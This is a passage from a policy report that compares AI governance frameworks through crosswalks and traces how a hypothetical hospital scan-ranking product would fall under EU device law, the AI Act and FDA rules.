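1. Write down who will use the table and what question it should answer. "Which of the Act's duties does our ISO certificate help with?" needs a different table from "Where can our engineers read more about oversight?"
2. Split each document into single obligations, since one sentence can contain several.
3. Look for pairs that concern the same thing and require the same action.
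4. Label how the two obligations relate.
5. Record the reason for each label, and ask other experts to review a sample before mapping the rest.

*UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026), a study of AI in transport systems, applies the matching rule strictly. It keeps checking a dataset for completeness separate from checking it for unfair bias because these are different actions, even though both concern the dataset.

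Scarfone and colleagues describe several styles of labelling, one of which borrows five labels from set theory. In the table, document A requires a company to give overseers a stop button and train them to use it.

| Label for A | Document B requires | Does meeting B also meet A? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A stop button and instruction in its use | Yes |
| Subset of B | A stop button, training and a yearly test of the button | Yes |
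| Superset of B | A stop button | Only in part |
| Intersects with B | A stop button and a log of each use | Only in part |
| No relationship | A record of where the training data came from | No |

The mapper must also say whether the label is based on wording, meaning or practical results. Two NIST frameworks have nearly identical rules on managing login credentials, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The rules only intersect in wording, but they are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people.

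None of the five labels marks a contradiction, such as one document requiring a company to delete records that another requires it to keep. A different mapping style in the NIST guide includes the label "contrary" for such cases.

### Joining two crosswalks

Labels matter most when someone joins two crosswalks, say from A to B and from B to C. If A is a "subset of" B and B is a "subset of" C, then A is also a subset of C. For example, if A requires a stop button, B requires a stop button and training, and C requires both plus a yearly test, then anyone who meets C also meets A.

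If A "intersects with" B and B "intersects with" C, it does not follow that A intersects with C. Suppose A requires training and a stop button, B a stop button and a log, and C a log and a yearly audit. A and C each overlap with B but have nothing in common with each other. Someone who joined the two mapping tables without checking the relationship labels could report a match that does not exist. Even a chain of subsets is reliable only if both tables compare the same thing, such as meaning.

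### Human oversight in three documents

Article 14 of the AI Act contains seven duties for providers of high-risk systems, not counting a statement of purpose and a special rule on biometric identification. The NIST framework has about five outcomes on human oversight, and ISO/IEC 42001 has about five relevant controls. The table lists each duty beside its closest matches in the other two documents.

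| Article 14 duty | Closest NIST outcome | Closest ISO/IEC 42001 control |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people can oversee it in use | None | None |
| Fit oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and setting | Define and document oversight processes | None |
| Let overseers understand its limits and notice malfunctions | Document its limits and how people will oversee its output | Monitor it in operation; give users the information they need |
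| Help overseers stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much | None | None |
| Let overseers interpret its output correctly | Document its limits and how people will oversee its output | Give users the information they need |
| Let overseers ignore or reverse its output | Have ways to override or switch off a misbehaving system | None |
| Let overseers stop it | Have ways to override or switch off a misbehaving system | None |

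Two NIST outcomes have no match in Article 14: defining who is responsible for oversight, and making sure operators are proficient. Three ISO controls also have no match there: assigning roles, documenting staff competence, and defining processes for responsible use. A crosswalk limited to Article 14 would omit Article 26, which covers some of this by requiring companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people.

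| What the count measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Article 14 duties with a match in NIST | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| NIST outcomes with a match in Article 14 | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Article 14 duties with a match in ISO/IEC 42001 | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 controls with a match in Article 14 | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The same matches give a different percentage depending on which document is mapped onto the other, because the documents have different numbers of items and one outcome can match two duties. A claim that two documents "overlap by 60%" therefore means little without the direction of the mapping.

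The labels make a bigger difference. Every match in the table is labelled "intersects with", so following the NIST framework does not by itself fully satisfy any of the seven duties. For example, NIST asks for a way to switch off a misbehaving system, which the hypothetical hiring-software company could provide with a remote switch at its headquarters. But Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the software can stop it, and a recruiter overseeing it at a customer's office could not reach that switch.

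Here too, two requirements can each overlap with a third without overlapping with each other. ISO/IEC 42001's processes for responsible use overlap with NIST's oversight processes, which overlap with the Article 14 duty to match oversight to the risks. But a company could define responsible use without deciding how much oversight each risk requires.

Another mapper could reach different totals. The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 mentions reviewers with authority to override a system, so a mapper who accepts looser matches might match responsible use to the duty on reversing outputs. That would raise the ISO figures to 3 of 7 and 3 of 5. Butt and colleagues split the same subject into five obligations from the Act, seven from ISO/IEC 42001 and three from NIST.

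The Art of Service's *AI governance* page shows a similar asymmetry for whole documents. It counts compliance with the AI Act as evidence for 22 of the 38 requirements in ISO/IEC 42001, but compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 as evidence for 17 of the Act's 43. These are a vendor's own counts, so they illustrate the asymmetry but don't measure it reliably.

### Who made the existing crosswalks

NIST hosts the best-known collection of mapping tables, but other organizations made many of them. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page credits Microsoft with the table for ISO/IEC 42001. It credits INCITS/AI, the US committee that follows SC 42's work, with the tables for ISO's guides to AI risk management and impact assessment.

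The NIST table for ISO/IEC 42001 lists outcomes beside clauses without specifying how they are related. For example, the outcome on setting out the risk-management process in transparent policies is matched to three clauses on assessing and treating risk. Readers can use the table to find the relevant clauses, but not to tell whether those clauses are enough to achieve the outcome. The revised table for the NIST framework and ISO's risk guide is even coarser, matching the whole Govern function to a long list of clauses.

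Singapore's mappings have the same weakness. The table NIST (2023) made with Singapore's media regulator maps a single group of NIST outcomes to items in nine areas of the AI Verify testing framework, from fairness to security. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches five ISO/IEC 42001 controls on resources to one item. Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the 2023 table as guiding users on how adopting one framework can meet the other's criteria. But the table has no labels, so it can suggest where to look but cannot show that the criteria are met.

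The crosswalk between the NIST framework and Japan's business guidelines is more informative because it has a column explaining notable similarities and differences. All these official tables appear to rest on their makers' judgement, without a published check by a second team.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues, from the auditing firm Eticas, map their risk categories to 18 frameworks and label the matches. They treat the leaking of personal data as an exact match for an entry in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a close match for the data-privacy risk in NIST's generative AI profile, and only a narrow match for the AI Act's rule on confidentiality attacks.

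### Two attempts to combine the documents

Butt and colleagues went further than matching by splitting ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and the NIST framework into 154 obligations and merging these into 12 controls in eight domains, such as data governance and human oversight. They used the stricter obligation where there was one and combined obligations when neither covered the other, as with Article 14 of the AI Act and the ISO material on oversight.

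The researchers then wrote software that followed every link between obligations, controls and supporting documents, and ran it on four invented transport systems. It found no broken links. They acknowledge that this shows only that their catalogue is consistent, not that the mappings are correct. No independent team had repeated the coding, but the researchers plan to have two practitioners recode 30 of the obligations.

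The study cites groups of ISO controls that do not exist, an error that an independent check would probably have caught. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 has nine groups of controls, numbered A.2 to A.10, but the study cites numbers up to A.18, including A.15 for human oversight. The software still reported complete traceability because it compared the links with the researchers' own catalogue, not with the standard.

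Dhiman worked alone from published documents. His August 2026 taxonomy compares the same three documents on five layers (purpose, the thing governed, the idea of risk, controls and evidence) and sorts their content into eight domains. He applies it to two hypothetical systems, one for medical scans and one for credit scoring, but nobody has tested it in a company. Butt and colleagues also arrived at eight domains, but the match is weak support for either list, because Dhiman cites their study in support of his and the two lists differ. For example, Dhiman has a domain for accountability, while Butt and colleagues have one for incidents.

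### How often mappers agree

Evidence from neighbouring fields suggests people can agree fairly well on simple comparisons. For *RegDivergence-101* (2026), two annotators labelled 101 pairs of life-science rules from different jurisdictions as agreeing, diverging or "silent". They chose the same label for 90% of the pairs. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.85 overall. It was 0.98 for the "silent" label and about 0.8 for the other two.

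The result probably overstates how often people making crosswalks would agree. The annotators received pairs to compare, while someone making a crosswalk also has to find them among thousands of possible combinations. The annotators also did not choose among labels such as "subset of" and "intersects with", which require finer distinctions. But they worked from different instructions and neither had formal regulatory credentials, so trained mappers with a shared rulebook might agree more often.

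Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues (2026), in *AspisAI*, tested mappings of security and privacy standards. Four of the seven links they compared with NIST's published references matched exactly, and the other three pointed to related controls in the same family. Seven links are too few for a reliable accuracy rate. A simple program that matched keywords did badly, with an F1 score of about 0.30. (F1 combines how many of the program's matches were right with how many of the right matches it found, and 1 is perfect.)

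Language models can compare the meanings of texts as well as their wording, but there is less evidence on how reliably they do so. In *RegDivergence-101*, a repeat check of one model's labels on 36 pairs gave a kappa of only 0.54. Butt and colleagues cite PASTA, a tool that rates AI systems against policies. In a study with 12 participants, its ratings against five policies correlated moderately with those of experts. Rating systems against policies is a different task from mapping policies to one another, and newer models may do better at both.

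Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues use a language model to propose matches but not to approve them. Their software rejects a proposal if either requirement is missing from its catalogue, if the label is not on a permitted list, or if the match conflicts with NIST's references. These checks are a sensible guard against invented control numbers, provided someone has built the catalogue from the real standard. They help less with new AI standards, which may have no trusted reference mapping.

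Paywalls can also make mappings less accurate. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to an AI coding tool, includes a crosswalk to 17 frameworks. It marks its control numbers for ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, as unverified because only secondary summaries were available. This warning makes the crosswalk more useful to an auditor than one that gives numbers from the same summaries without a warning.

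### Where a good match still misleads

Dhiman argues that the three documents differ in ways that careful matching cannot remove. The simplest difference is legal status. The label "equal" means that an ISO control and an article of the AI Act match in content, not in legal force.

The documents also govern different things. ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation, so a company-wide policy on checking training data might satisfy an ISO auditor, but Article 10 of the Act sets requirements for the data behind each high-risk system. A company with three such systems could match its policy to Article 10 in one row of the mapping and still have three sets of data to check.

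Finally, the documents differ on what makes a system risky. Hiring software is generally high-risk under the Act because the Act lists hiring as a high-risk use. Under the NIST framework, a company measures the risk in context and might find it low after good test results. Dhiman recommends recording both results so that a favourable measurement never replaces the legal classification.

### Does sharing evidence save work?

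One argument for combined controls is that separate programmes make staff produce the same evidence several times. Dhiman proposes a single register that lists, for each control, every document it serves. Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues simulated an energy company that had an approved access policy and 95% coverage for multi-factor login, above the 90% their rule required. One check of that evidence counted towards ISO/IEC 27001, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme.

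Governments make the same case. NIST (2025) published a crosswalk between its generative AI profile and AI Verify. According to the AI Verify Foundation, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the crosswalk would make it easier for businesses to meet AI safety obligations in Singapore and the US. ZDNET's *Singapore and US sync up on AI governance* reported that the 2023 mapping aimed to reduce the cost of meeting multiple requirements, so both sources describe expected rather than measured benefits.

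Butt and colleagues calculate that 20 shared documents could replace 37 separate ones, a 45.9% reduction, for a transport system with parts in vehicles, at the roadside and in the cloud. For a small rural junction, 12 could replace 16, a 25% reduction. These reductions depend on the list of separate documents, which the researchers drew up themselves. If the list for the transport system had 33 entries, the reduction would be 39.4%, and if it had 41, the reduction would be 51.2%.

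The calculation also counts documents instead of hours. One file that has to satisfy three auditors could take as long to write as three shorter ones. Neither Dhiman nor Butt and colleagues timed a company doing the work, and Dhiman leaves measuring the savings to future research. Sharing evidence probably saves some effort, especially on records such as test results, but this study is too weak a basis for budgeting a 46% cut.

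A shared register also cannot replace a crosswalk for every purpose. If one control includes everything in an ISO requirement and everything in an article of the Act, a company that meets the control meets both, but the control does not show how the requirement and the article relate to each other. A company that has only an ISO certificate would still need a direct comparison to find out what the Act adds.

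### Keeping a crosswalk current

The register's clearest advantage may be that it is easier to maintain. Mapping each pair of 18 frameworks would take 153 tables, and a change to one framework would affect 17 of them. Mapping each framework to a shared list would take 18 tables, and the same change would affect only one.

Someone still has to notice the change, and draft standards can change quickly. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used working documents from January 2026 in which prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN 18229-2 covered accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 then split the first group of subjects into three parts, and part 1 became the record-keeping standard. A crosswalk made in spring that listed part 1 for human oversight would then have pointed readers to the wrong standard.

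Official tables can also be out of date. NIST did not replace its January 2023 crosswalk to ISO's AI risk guide until August 2025. In June 2026, NIST's table for ISO/IEC 42001 still referred to the standard's final draft. The published text should differ little from the draft, but users have to check.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues handle changes to their taxonomy by recording which version each audit used and redirecting retired identifiers to new ones. When they broadened "PII leakage" (the leaking of personally identifiable information) into "sensitive information leakage", the old identifier kept working. Someone still has to review the mappings that used it, because an exact match for the narrower category may be only a partial match for the broader one.

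Version 2.0 of the NIST framework could require a much larger review. In version 1.0, Govern 3.2, the outcome on responsibility for human oversight, belongs to the workforce diversity group that the White House's instructions affect. If NIST deletes or renumbers that group, every crosswalk that cites Govern 3.2, including Butt and colleagues' catalogue, will need a correction, even if the advice on oversight stays the same. Their software lets a user change one obligation without rebuilding the rest, but they have not measured how long an update takes.

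## One product under several sets of rules

In the European Union and the United States, a hypothetical company sells software that ranks hospital scans by urgency. If the software finds signs of a brain bleed, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's list. It doesn't make the final diagnosis, but if it wrongly ranks a scan last, the patient could wait for hours. Both the EU and the US therefore regulate it as a medical device.

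### The rules for the scan software

EU law sorts medical devices into classes from I to III. The scan software would be at least class IIa, so a notified body must assess it before it goes on sale. Its class also determines its status under the AI Act. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group explains in MDCG 2025-6, a set of 36 questions and answers, that AI that is itself a medical device is high-risk whenever device law requires a notified body to assess it (MDCG, 2025). The guidance, which the EU's AI Board also endorsed, is not legally binding.

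The company cannot avoid the high-risk rules by describing its ranking as a convenience. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 excludes AI used only for purposes such as service efficiency from the meaning of "safety component", unless its failure would endanger people. But the scan software is itself a device, so it can count as high-risk without being a safety component.

| Rule | What it requires | Who checks | When |
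|---|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Devices Regulation | Clinical evidence, risk management, a quality system, monitoring after sale | A notified body, then national authorities | Now |
| EU AI Act: high-risk rules | Checks on training data, logs, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity | The same notified body, then national authorities | From 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act: AI literacy | Measures to help staff understand the AI they work with | National authorities | Now |
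| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A legal basis for using patients' data, and no more data than necessary | Data protection authorities | Now |
| EU Product Liability Directive, revised | Compensation for people injured by defective software | Courts | Products first sold after 9 December 2026 |
| US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | FDA clearance, a quality system, a cybersecurity plan, reports of injuries | FDA | Before sale, and in later inspections |
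| US health privacy law (HIPAA) | Safeguards for patients' records | Department of Health and Human Services | Now |
| Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act | No discrimination by hospitals that take federal money | Department of Health and Human Services | Now |

The company would use several standards to meet these laws. ISO 13485 covers its quality system, ISO 14971 its risk management, IEC 62304 its software life cycle and IEC 81001-5-1 the security of health software. For the AI Act, it would add EN 18286 on quality management, and EN 18228 on risk once JTC 21 finishes it.

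The August 2028 date is open to argument. Annex III of the AI Act, the list of high-risk uses, includes systems for triaging emergency patients, and the duties for that list start earlier, on 2 December 2027. Software that ranks emergency scans could fall under both Annex III and the product rules. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, such software follows the assessment procedure in device law, but the regulation does not expressly specify which date applies. MDCG's view that the product rules alone should prevail supports the later date, though a cautious company would prepare for the earlier one.

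### Work done twice

The AI Act and EU device law both require risk management, a quality system, technical documentation and monitoring after sale, so a company that treated the AI Act as a separate project would duplicate this work. MDCG strongly encourages manufacturers to add the AI material to the files they already keep, and Article 11 of the Act calls for a single set of technical documentation. For the scan software, most of the new material would concern automatic logs, bias in the training data and how radiologists can oversee the ranking.

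The company cannot merge its EU and US files in this way. It can reuse a test report, but it must make separate submissions to the FDA and the notified body. Some of the repetition is useful. The AI Act requires data that reflect the places where people will use the system, and the FDA generally expects data that represent American patients. A test in Texas hospitals would not show that the software misreads images from a scanner that only European hospitals use.

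### The same word with different meanings

The EU's device law, its AI Act and US device law also define important terms differently.

| | EU device law | EU AI Act | US device law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks count? | Harm to health, weighed against the medical benefit | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Risks to health, weighed against the probable benefit |
| What must the company report? | Death or serious harm to health that the device caused or might have caused, normally within 15 days | For medical devices, only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, normally within 15 days | Death or serious injury that the device may have contributed to, and malfunctions likely to cause either if repeated, normally within 30 days |
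| Which changes need a new assessment? | Those that could affect safety, performance or intended use | Those the first assessment did not foresee that affect compliance, and any that alter the intended purpose | Those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |

Suppose a fault sends a scan showing a brain bleed to the bottom of the list, and a nurse notices in time. The company would probably have to report the near miss under both device laws but not under the AI Act. Now suppose the software consistently ranks women's scans slightly too low, but radiologists still read all of them early enough to prevent injury. Device law might not require a report, but the AI Act could if the pattern amounted to unlawful discrimination.

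Article 73 of the AI Act limits the reporting duty for medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights obligations, so that companies do not have to report the same injury to two authorities. Companies still need staff who can recognise both injuries and rights breaches. A hospital's complaint about a late diagnosis may not mention that the patient was a woman, which staff may need to know to recognise possible discrimination.

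Changes to the software are harder to handle. The company might want to retrain its model for a new make of scanner. If the FDA has approved a change control plan that covers this, the company needs no new US submission. According to MDCG, changes that a notified body assessed in advance are neither substantial modifications under the AI Act nor changes to the certified device under EU device law. The company could therefore submit much the same plan in the US and the EU.

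MDCG's answer refers mainly to devices that keep learning after sale. A model that the company retrains once a year probably qualifies too, since the Act's definition of a substantial modification excludes planned changes. But the guidance treats "substantial modification" as the AI Act's own concept and leaves the details to European Commission guidelines. MDCG expects future EU guidance on change plans to build on the guidance that an international group of device regulators is working on.

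### Gaps between authorities

Bisconti and Galisai warn that when one authority oversees a sector and another oversees digital technology, each may assume the other is checking a particular safeguard. This could happen with the scan software even if it never malfunctions. After six months, radiologists might trust the ranking so much that they leave low-ranked scans until the end of their shift. A device authority could see this as a hospital management problem, while a hospital inspector could see it as a technology problem. In the US, the FDA regulates devices but not how doctors practise medicine.

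The AI Act partly closes this gap by requiring hospitals to monitor high-risk systems and tell the manufacturer about risks. This helps only if the hospital measures how long low-ranked patients wait.

Another gap arises when a hospital builds the software itself. EU device law lets hospitals make devices for their own use without a notified body, subject to conditions. Because the AI Act classes a device as high-risk only if it needs a notified body, MDCG concludes that the hospital's version is not high-risk. Yet that version could be used on the same patients and make the same errors as the commercial product. A hospital knows its own scanners and patients well, which is a reason for lighter rules, but it may have less experience in testing AI than a specialist company. MDCG acknowledged the possible risks of these devices and promised more guidance.

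### Do any of the rules truly conflict?

Two rules conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other. If one is merely stricter, a company can satisfy both by following the stricter rule.

The most commonly alleged conflict concerns bias. To check whether its software ranks scans from some ethnic groups too low, the company needs to know patients' ethnicity. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, and bans most uses of data on ethnicity or health unless a specific exception applies.

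The EU has largely resolved this conflict. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Union added in July 2026 to replace an earlier and narrower provision, allows companies to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if they meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects patients' privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
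- Only authorised staff have access.
- Other parties do not receive the data or gain access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data.

Data minimisation still applies under these conditions, since the company may use sensitive data only where strictly necessary. The provision already applies, so the company can test for bias now instead of waiting until 2028. It also allows hospitals to check the software on their own patients but does not require them to.

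Deleting the ethnicity data after correcting a bias could still be inconvenient, because the company may have to collect it again to test next year's version. But the company can keep the results, such as how many urgent scans the software missed in each group, and so document the test as required without keeping every patient's details.

The ban on access by other parties is harder to reconcile with the rest of the Act. Under Annex VII, a notified body must get full access to the training and test data where this is relevant and necessary. Article 4a mentions no exception for notified bodies. A court would probably read the provisions together and allow supervised access, since the legislators presumably did not mean to stop assessors from checking bias tests. Until the Commission or a court confirms this, the company could let the notified body run tests on the company's computers without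 copying the data, although even this might count as access.

The case for a conflict between the AI Act's duty to keep logs and the GDPR's limits on storing personal data is weaker. Article 19 of the Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, unless data protection law provides otherwise.

The other alleged conflict is about stopping a system. Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to let people intervene, but interrupting a surgical robot at the wrong moment could kill a patient. MDCG advises manufacturers not to allow intervention during critical parts of an operation by a highly autonomous system if intervening would put the patient at risk. Article 14 can be read to allow this, because it requires oversight to suit the risk and setting, and a stop to leave the system in a safe state. The scan software is an easier case, since switching it off returns the scans to the order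 they arrived in.

### The two lists in Annex I

The EU intends the AI Act and device law to apply together. The scan software is therefore not exempt from the Act under the principle lawyers often use to resolve a clash between two laws, which is to apply the more specific one. How far the Act's high-risk rules apply directly to a product depends on which of the two lists in Annex I includes the law that covers it.

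Section A now lists 11 laws, including those on medical devices, toys and lifts. Like the AI Act, they rely on harmonised standards for much of the detail. A high-risk product covered by one of these laws must meet the AI Act's requirements directly.

Section B covers products such as vehicles, aircraft, trains and ship equipment. In these industries, authorities usually approve designs against detailed technical rules, many of which follow international agreements. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to these products. The Commission is supposed to bring the Act's requirements into each sector's rules when it revises them, so that a carmaker, for example, does not need a separate AI assessment.

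Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but with a stronger obligation than aircraft have.

| Product | How the AI requirements reach it | What the Commission must do |
|---|---|---|
| Scan software (Section A) | Directly, as part of the device assessment | Identify overlapping duties that it can safely limit, by 2 August 2027 |
| Factory robot (Section B since July 2026) | Through machinery law | Add requirements that reflect the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028 |
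| Aircraft (Section B) | Through aviation rules | Take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it adopts new rules |

The machinery rules must give protection consistent with the AI Act and cover quality management, logs and incident reports. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, a robot maker can rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act. The instruction for aircraft has no deadline and gives the Commission more discretion. But aviation regulators already examine designs closely, so the weaker wording does not mean aircraft will be less safe than robots.

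### One assessment by one notified body

For products in Section A, the company follows the assessment procedure in the product law, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements at the same time. The company does not need a second procedure or a second certificate from another body. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. A manufacturer that adds high-risk AI keeps that option only if the standards or common specifications it follows cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

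A combined assessment may not fully examine every product. For devices in classes IIa and IIb, notified bodies can check the technical documentation for a representative sample of a manufacturer's products, and MDCG says this sampling continues under the AI Act. If the company sold five similar programs, the notified body might examine the AI documentation for only one of them before issuing the certificate.

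Notified bodies also need AI expertise. For now, the European Union lets bodies already approved under a Section A product law assess AI if they have passed checks on matters such as competence and independence. They must apply for full designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. In the regulation's preamble, this temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. Taken literally, the power would end about six months before the product duties begin, but the binding text sets only the deadline for applying. If many bodies apply late, manufacturers could face a queue just before August 2028.

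If the company lawfully sells one copy of its software before August 2028, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the high-risk rules. The 2026 regulation's preamble applies this exemption by type and model, whereas MDCG 2025-6 counted each unit separately. A significant design change ends the exemption, so the company could have a reason to postpone a useful update in Europe that it has already released in the US under its FDA plan. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and these may include some systems in public hospitals.

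The regulation also requires the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the AI Act with product laws, and guidance by 2 September 2027 with a template for monitoring plans. The Commission must also request standards that help companies comply with both sets of rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly bought itself time. That criticism is fair for the overlap with device law, where most of the relief depends on documents nobody has written yet, but less fair for bias testing, where the new legal basis already applies.

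### Cybersecurity: similar threats, separate standards

An attacker could add mislabelled scans to the training data so that the software learns to ignore certain bleeds. At least four sets of standards or guidance deal with attacks on AI or on the software around it.

| Document | Purpose | Legal basis or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Draft EN 18282 | Cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems | Requested for Article 15 of the AI Act; no legal effect until the Commission cites it |
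| Cyber Resilience Act standards | Security of digital products, often by product type | Requested for the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law |
| EN 304 223 | Baseline security for AI models and systems | Voluntary; no presumption of conformity with the AI Act |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on security threats to AI systems | Voluntary international guidance |

Nannini and colleagues count 17 standards that ETSI is developing for the Cyber Resilience Act, covering products such as browsers, routers and operating systems. They say draft EN 18282 covers attacks specific to AI, including risks that arise when an AI agent uses other software. They add that a major survey of attacks on agents appeared too late to influence the draft.

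There appears to be no published mapping between the four sets of rules, so a company that has protected its training data under EN 304 223 has no official way to tell how much of EN 18282 it already meets.

The laws are better connected than the standards. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. If employers install the hypothetical hiring software on their own computers, both laws could apply to it. Its maker could then use one declaration to show that it meets both sets of security requirements, provided the declaration covers AI-specific attacks such as poisoned training data. The main duties under the two laws start on 2 and 11 December 2027.

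The scan software cannot use this shortcut, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices. The maker has to show in the device assessment that the software meets Article 15, and also has to satisfy the security requirements in device law. In the US, the FDA requires a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the product's software components. Much of the evidence would be the same, but the maker has to present it separately.

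Security can also conflict with device safety. If an attacker finds a way to alter scans so that the software misses bleeds, the company should fix the weakness quickly. But if the fix involves retraining the model, the company also has to check that the model still finds bleeds in unaltered scans, and may need approval for the change. The company could reduce the delay by including this kind of fix in its change plans. Until the fix is ready, it could tell hospitals to switch off the ranking.

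### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act. For a high-risk system that costs about €170,000 to develop, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, together roughly 5% to 9% of the development cost. The study behind the assessment, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

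These figures predate both the final Act and its standards, and they do not measure the cost of overlap with device law. They do suggest that the largest avoidable cost is building a second quality system. The scan company already has one for its medical devices, and extending it should cost much less.

### Four proposed remedies

**Integrated management systems.** Dhiman recommends one shared set of controls and evidence for several frameworks, and the AI Act already lets device makers extend their quality systems. This remedy is the easiest to adopt because the company can start without waiting for a new law. The main objection is that it organises the paperwork without removing any legal duties. There is also no reliable estimate of the hours it would save.

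**Horizontal standards with sector profiles.** Under Bisconti and Galisai's proposal, a sector profile for clinical triage could set the minimum shares of urgent and non-urgent cases that the software must identify correctly. It could also require the software's confidence estimates to be equally reliable across groups of patients. A railway profile could use the same tests with different limits, so laboratories could reuse their tools and skills.

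This would give the scan company an agreed definition of "good enough", which it currently lacks. The objection is that it would cause delay. According to the 2026 regulation's preamble, the standards for joint compliance should build on those already cited in the Official Journal, and EN 18286 is still the only one cited for the AI Act. Sector committees would then need time to agree on the pass marks. There appears to be no published estimate of what the profiles would cost or save.

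**Mutual recognition.** The EU could accept an FDA clearance, or the FDA an EU certificate, so the company would need only one approval. A 1998 agreement between the EU and the US included medical devices, but that part never fully took effect. The Medical Device Single Audit Program is narrower and has worked better. It lets regulators in the US, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Japan use the results of one audit of a manufacturer's quality system. The EU has taken part only as an observer.

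The main objection to recognising whole approvals is that the regulators check different things. An FDA clearance can show that the scan software is equivalent to an older product, but not that its maker has assessed risks to fundamental rights, as the AI Act requires. Recognising only audits and test reports would be more realistic. Even this small step could save the company repeated inspections, though again there seems to be no reliable estimate of the saving.

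**Leaving AI to sector regulators.** In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B as part of a wider revision of device law. The European Parliament (2025) says the revision is meant to reduce the regulatory burden on manufacturers. As the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains, AI devices would no longer have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements directly, but the Commission could add specific rules later.

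The device industry supports this. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Device law already requires its maker to prove clinical validity and monitor safety, and the trade association argues that a separate procedure for the AI would duplicate this without adding a meaningful safety check. The argument is strongest on clinical evidence, where device law is more demanding than the AI Act. But the Act makes its checks part of the device assessment rather than a separate procedure, and it adds requirements that device law does not spell out, such as examining training data for bias.

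The non-profit Health Action International objects in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that AI devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose meaningful high-risk obligations. The proposal's wording gives this concern some support. According to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, the Commission would have to take the AI Act's requirements into account when adopting further rules for devices, which resembles the instruction for aircraft more than the stronger one for machinery.

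The European Parliament voted for the move on 26 March 2026. Medical Device Network quoted an observer who welcomed it but expected a "disorderly transition" before any benefits arrived. But in the deal of 7 May, the legislators kept medical devices in Section A, and MedTech Europe said the Council's position had prevailed. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects the question to be addressed mainly in the revision of device law, so the scan company's obligations could change again before August 2028.

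If legislators move medical devices, they could answer much of Health Action International's objection by copying the machinery provisions, which oblige the Commission to write equivalent requirements by a fixed date. The scan company would then follow one main law, and patients would not have to rely on the Commission choosing to add the missing safeguards.
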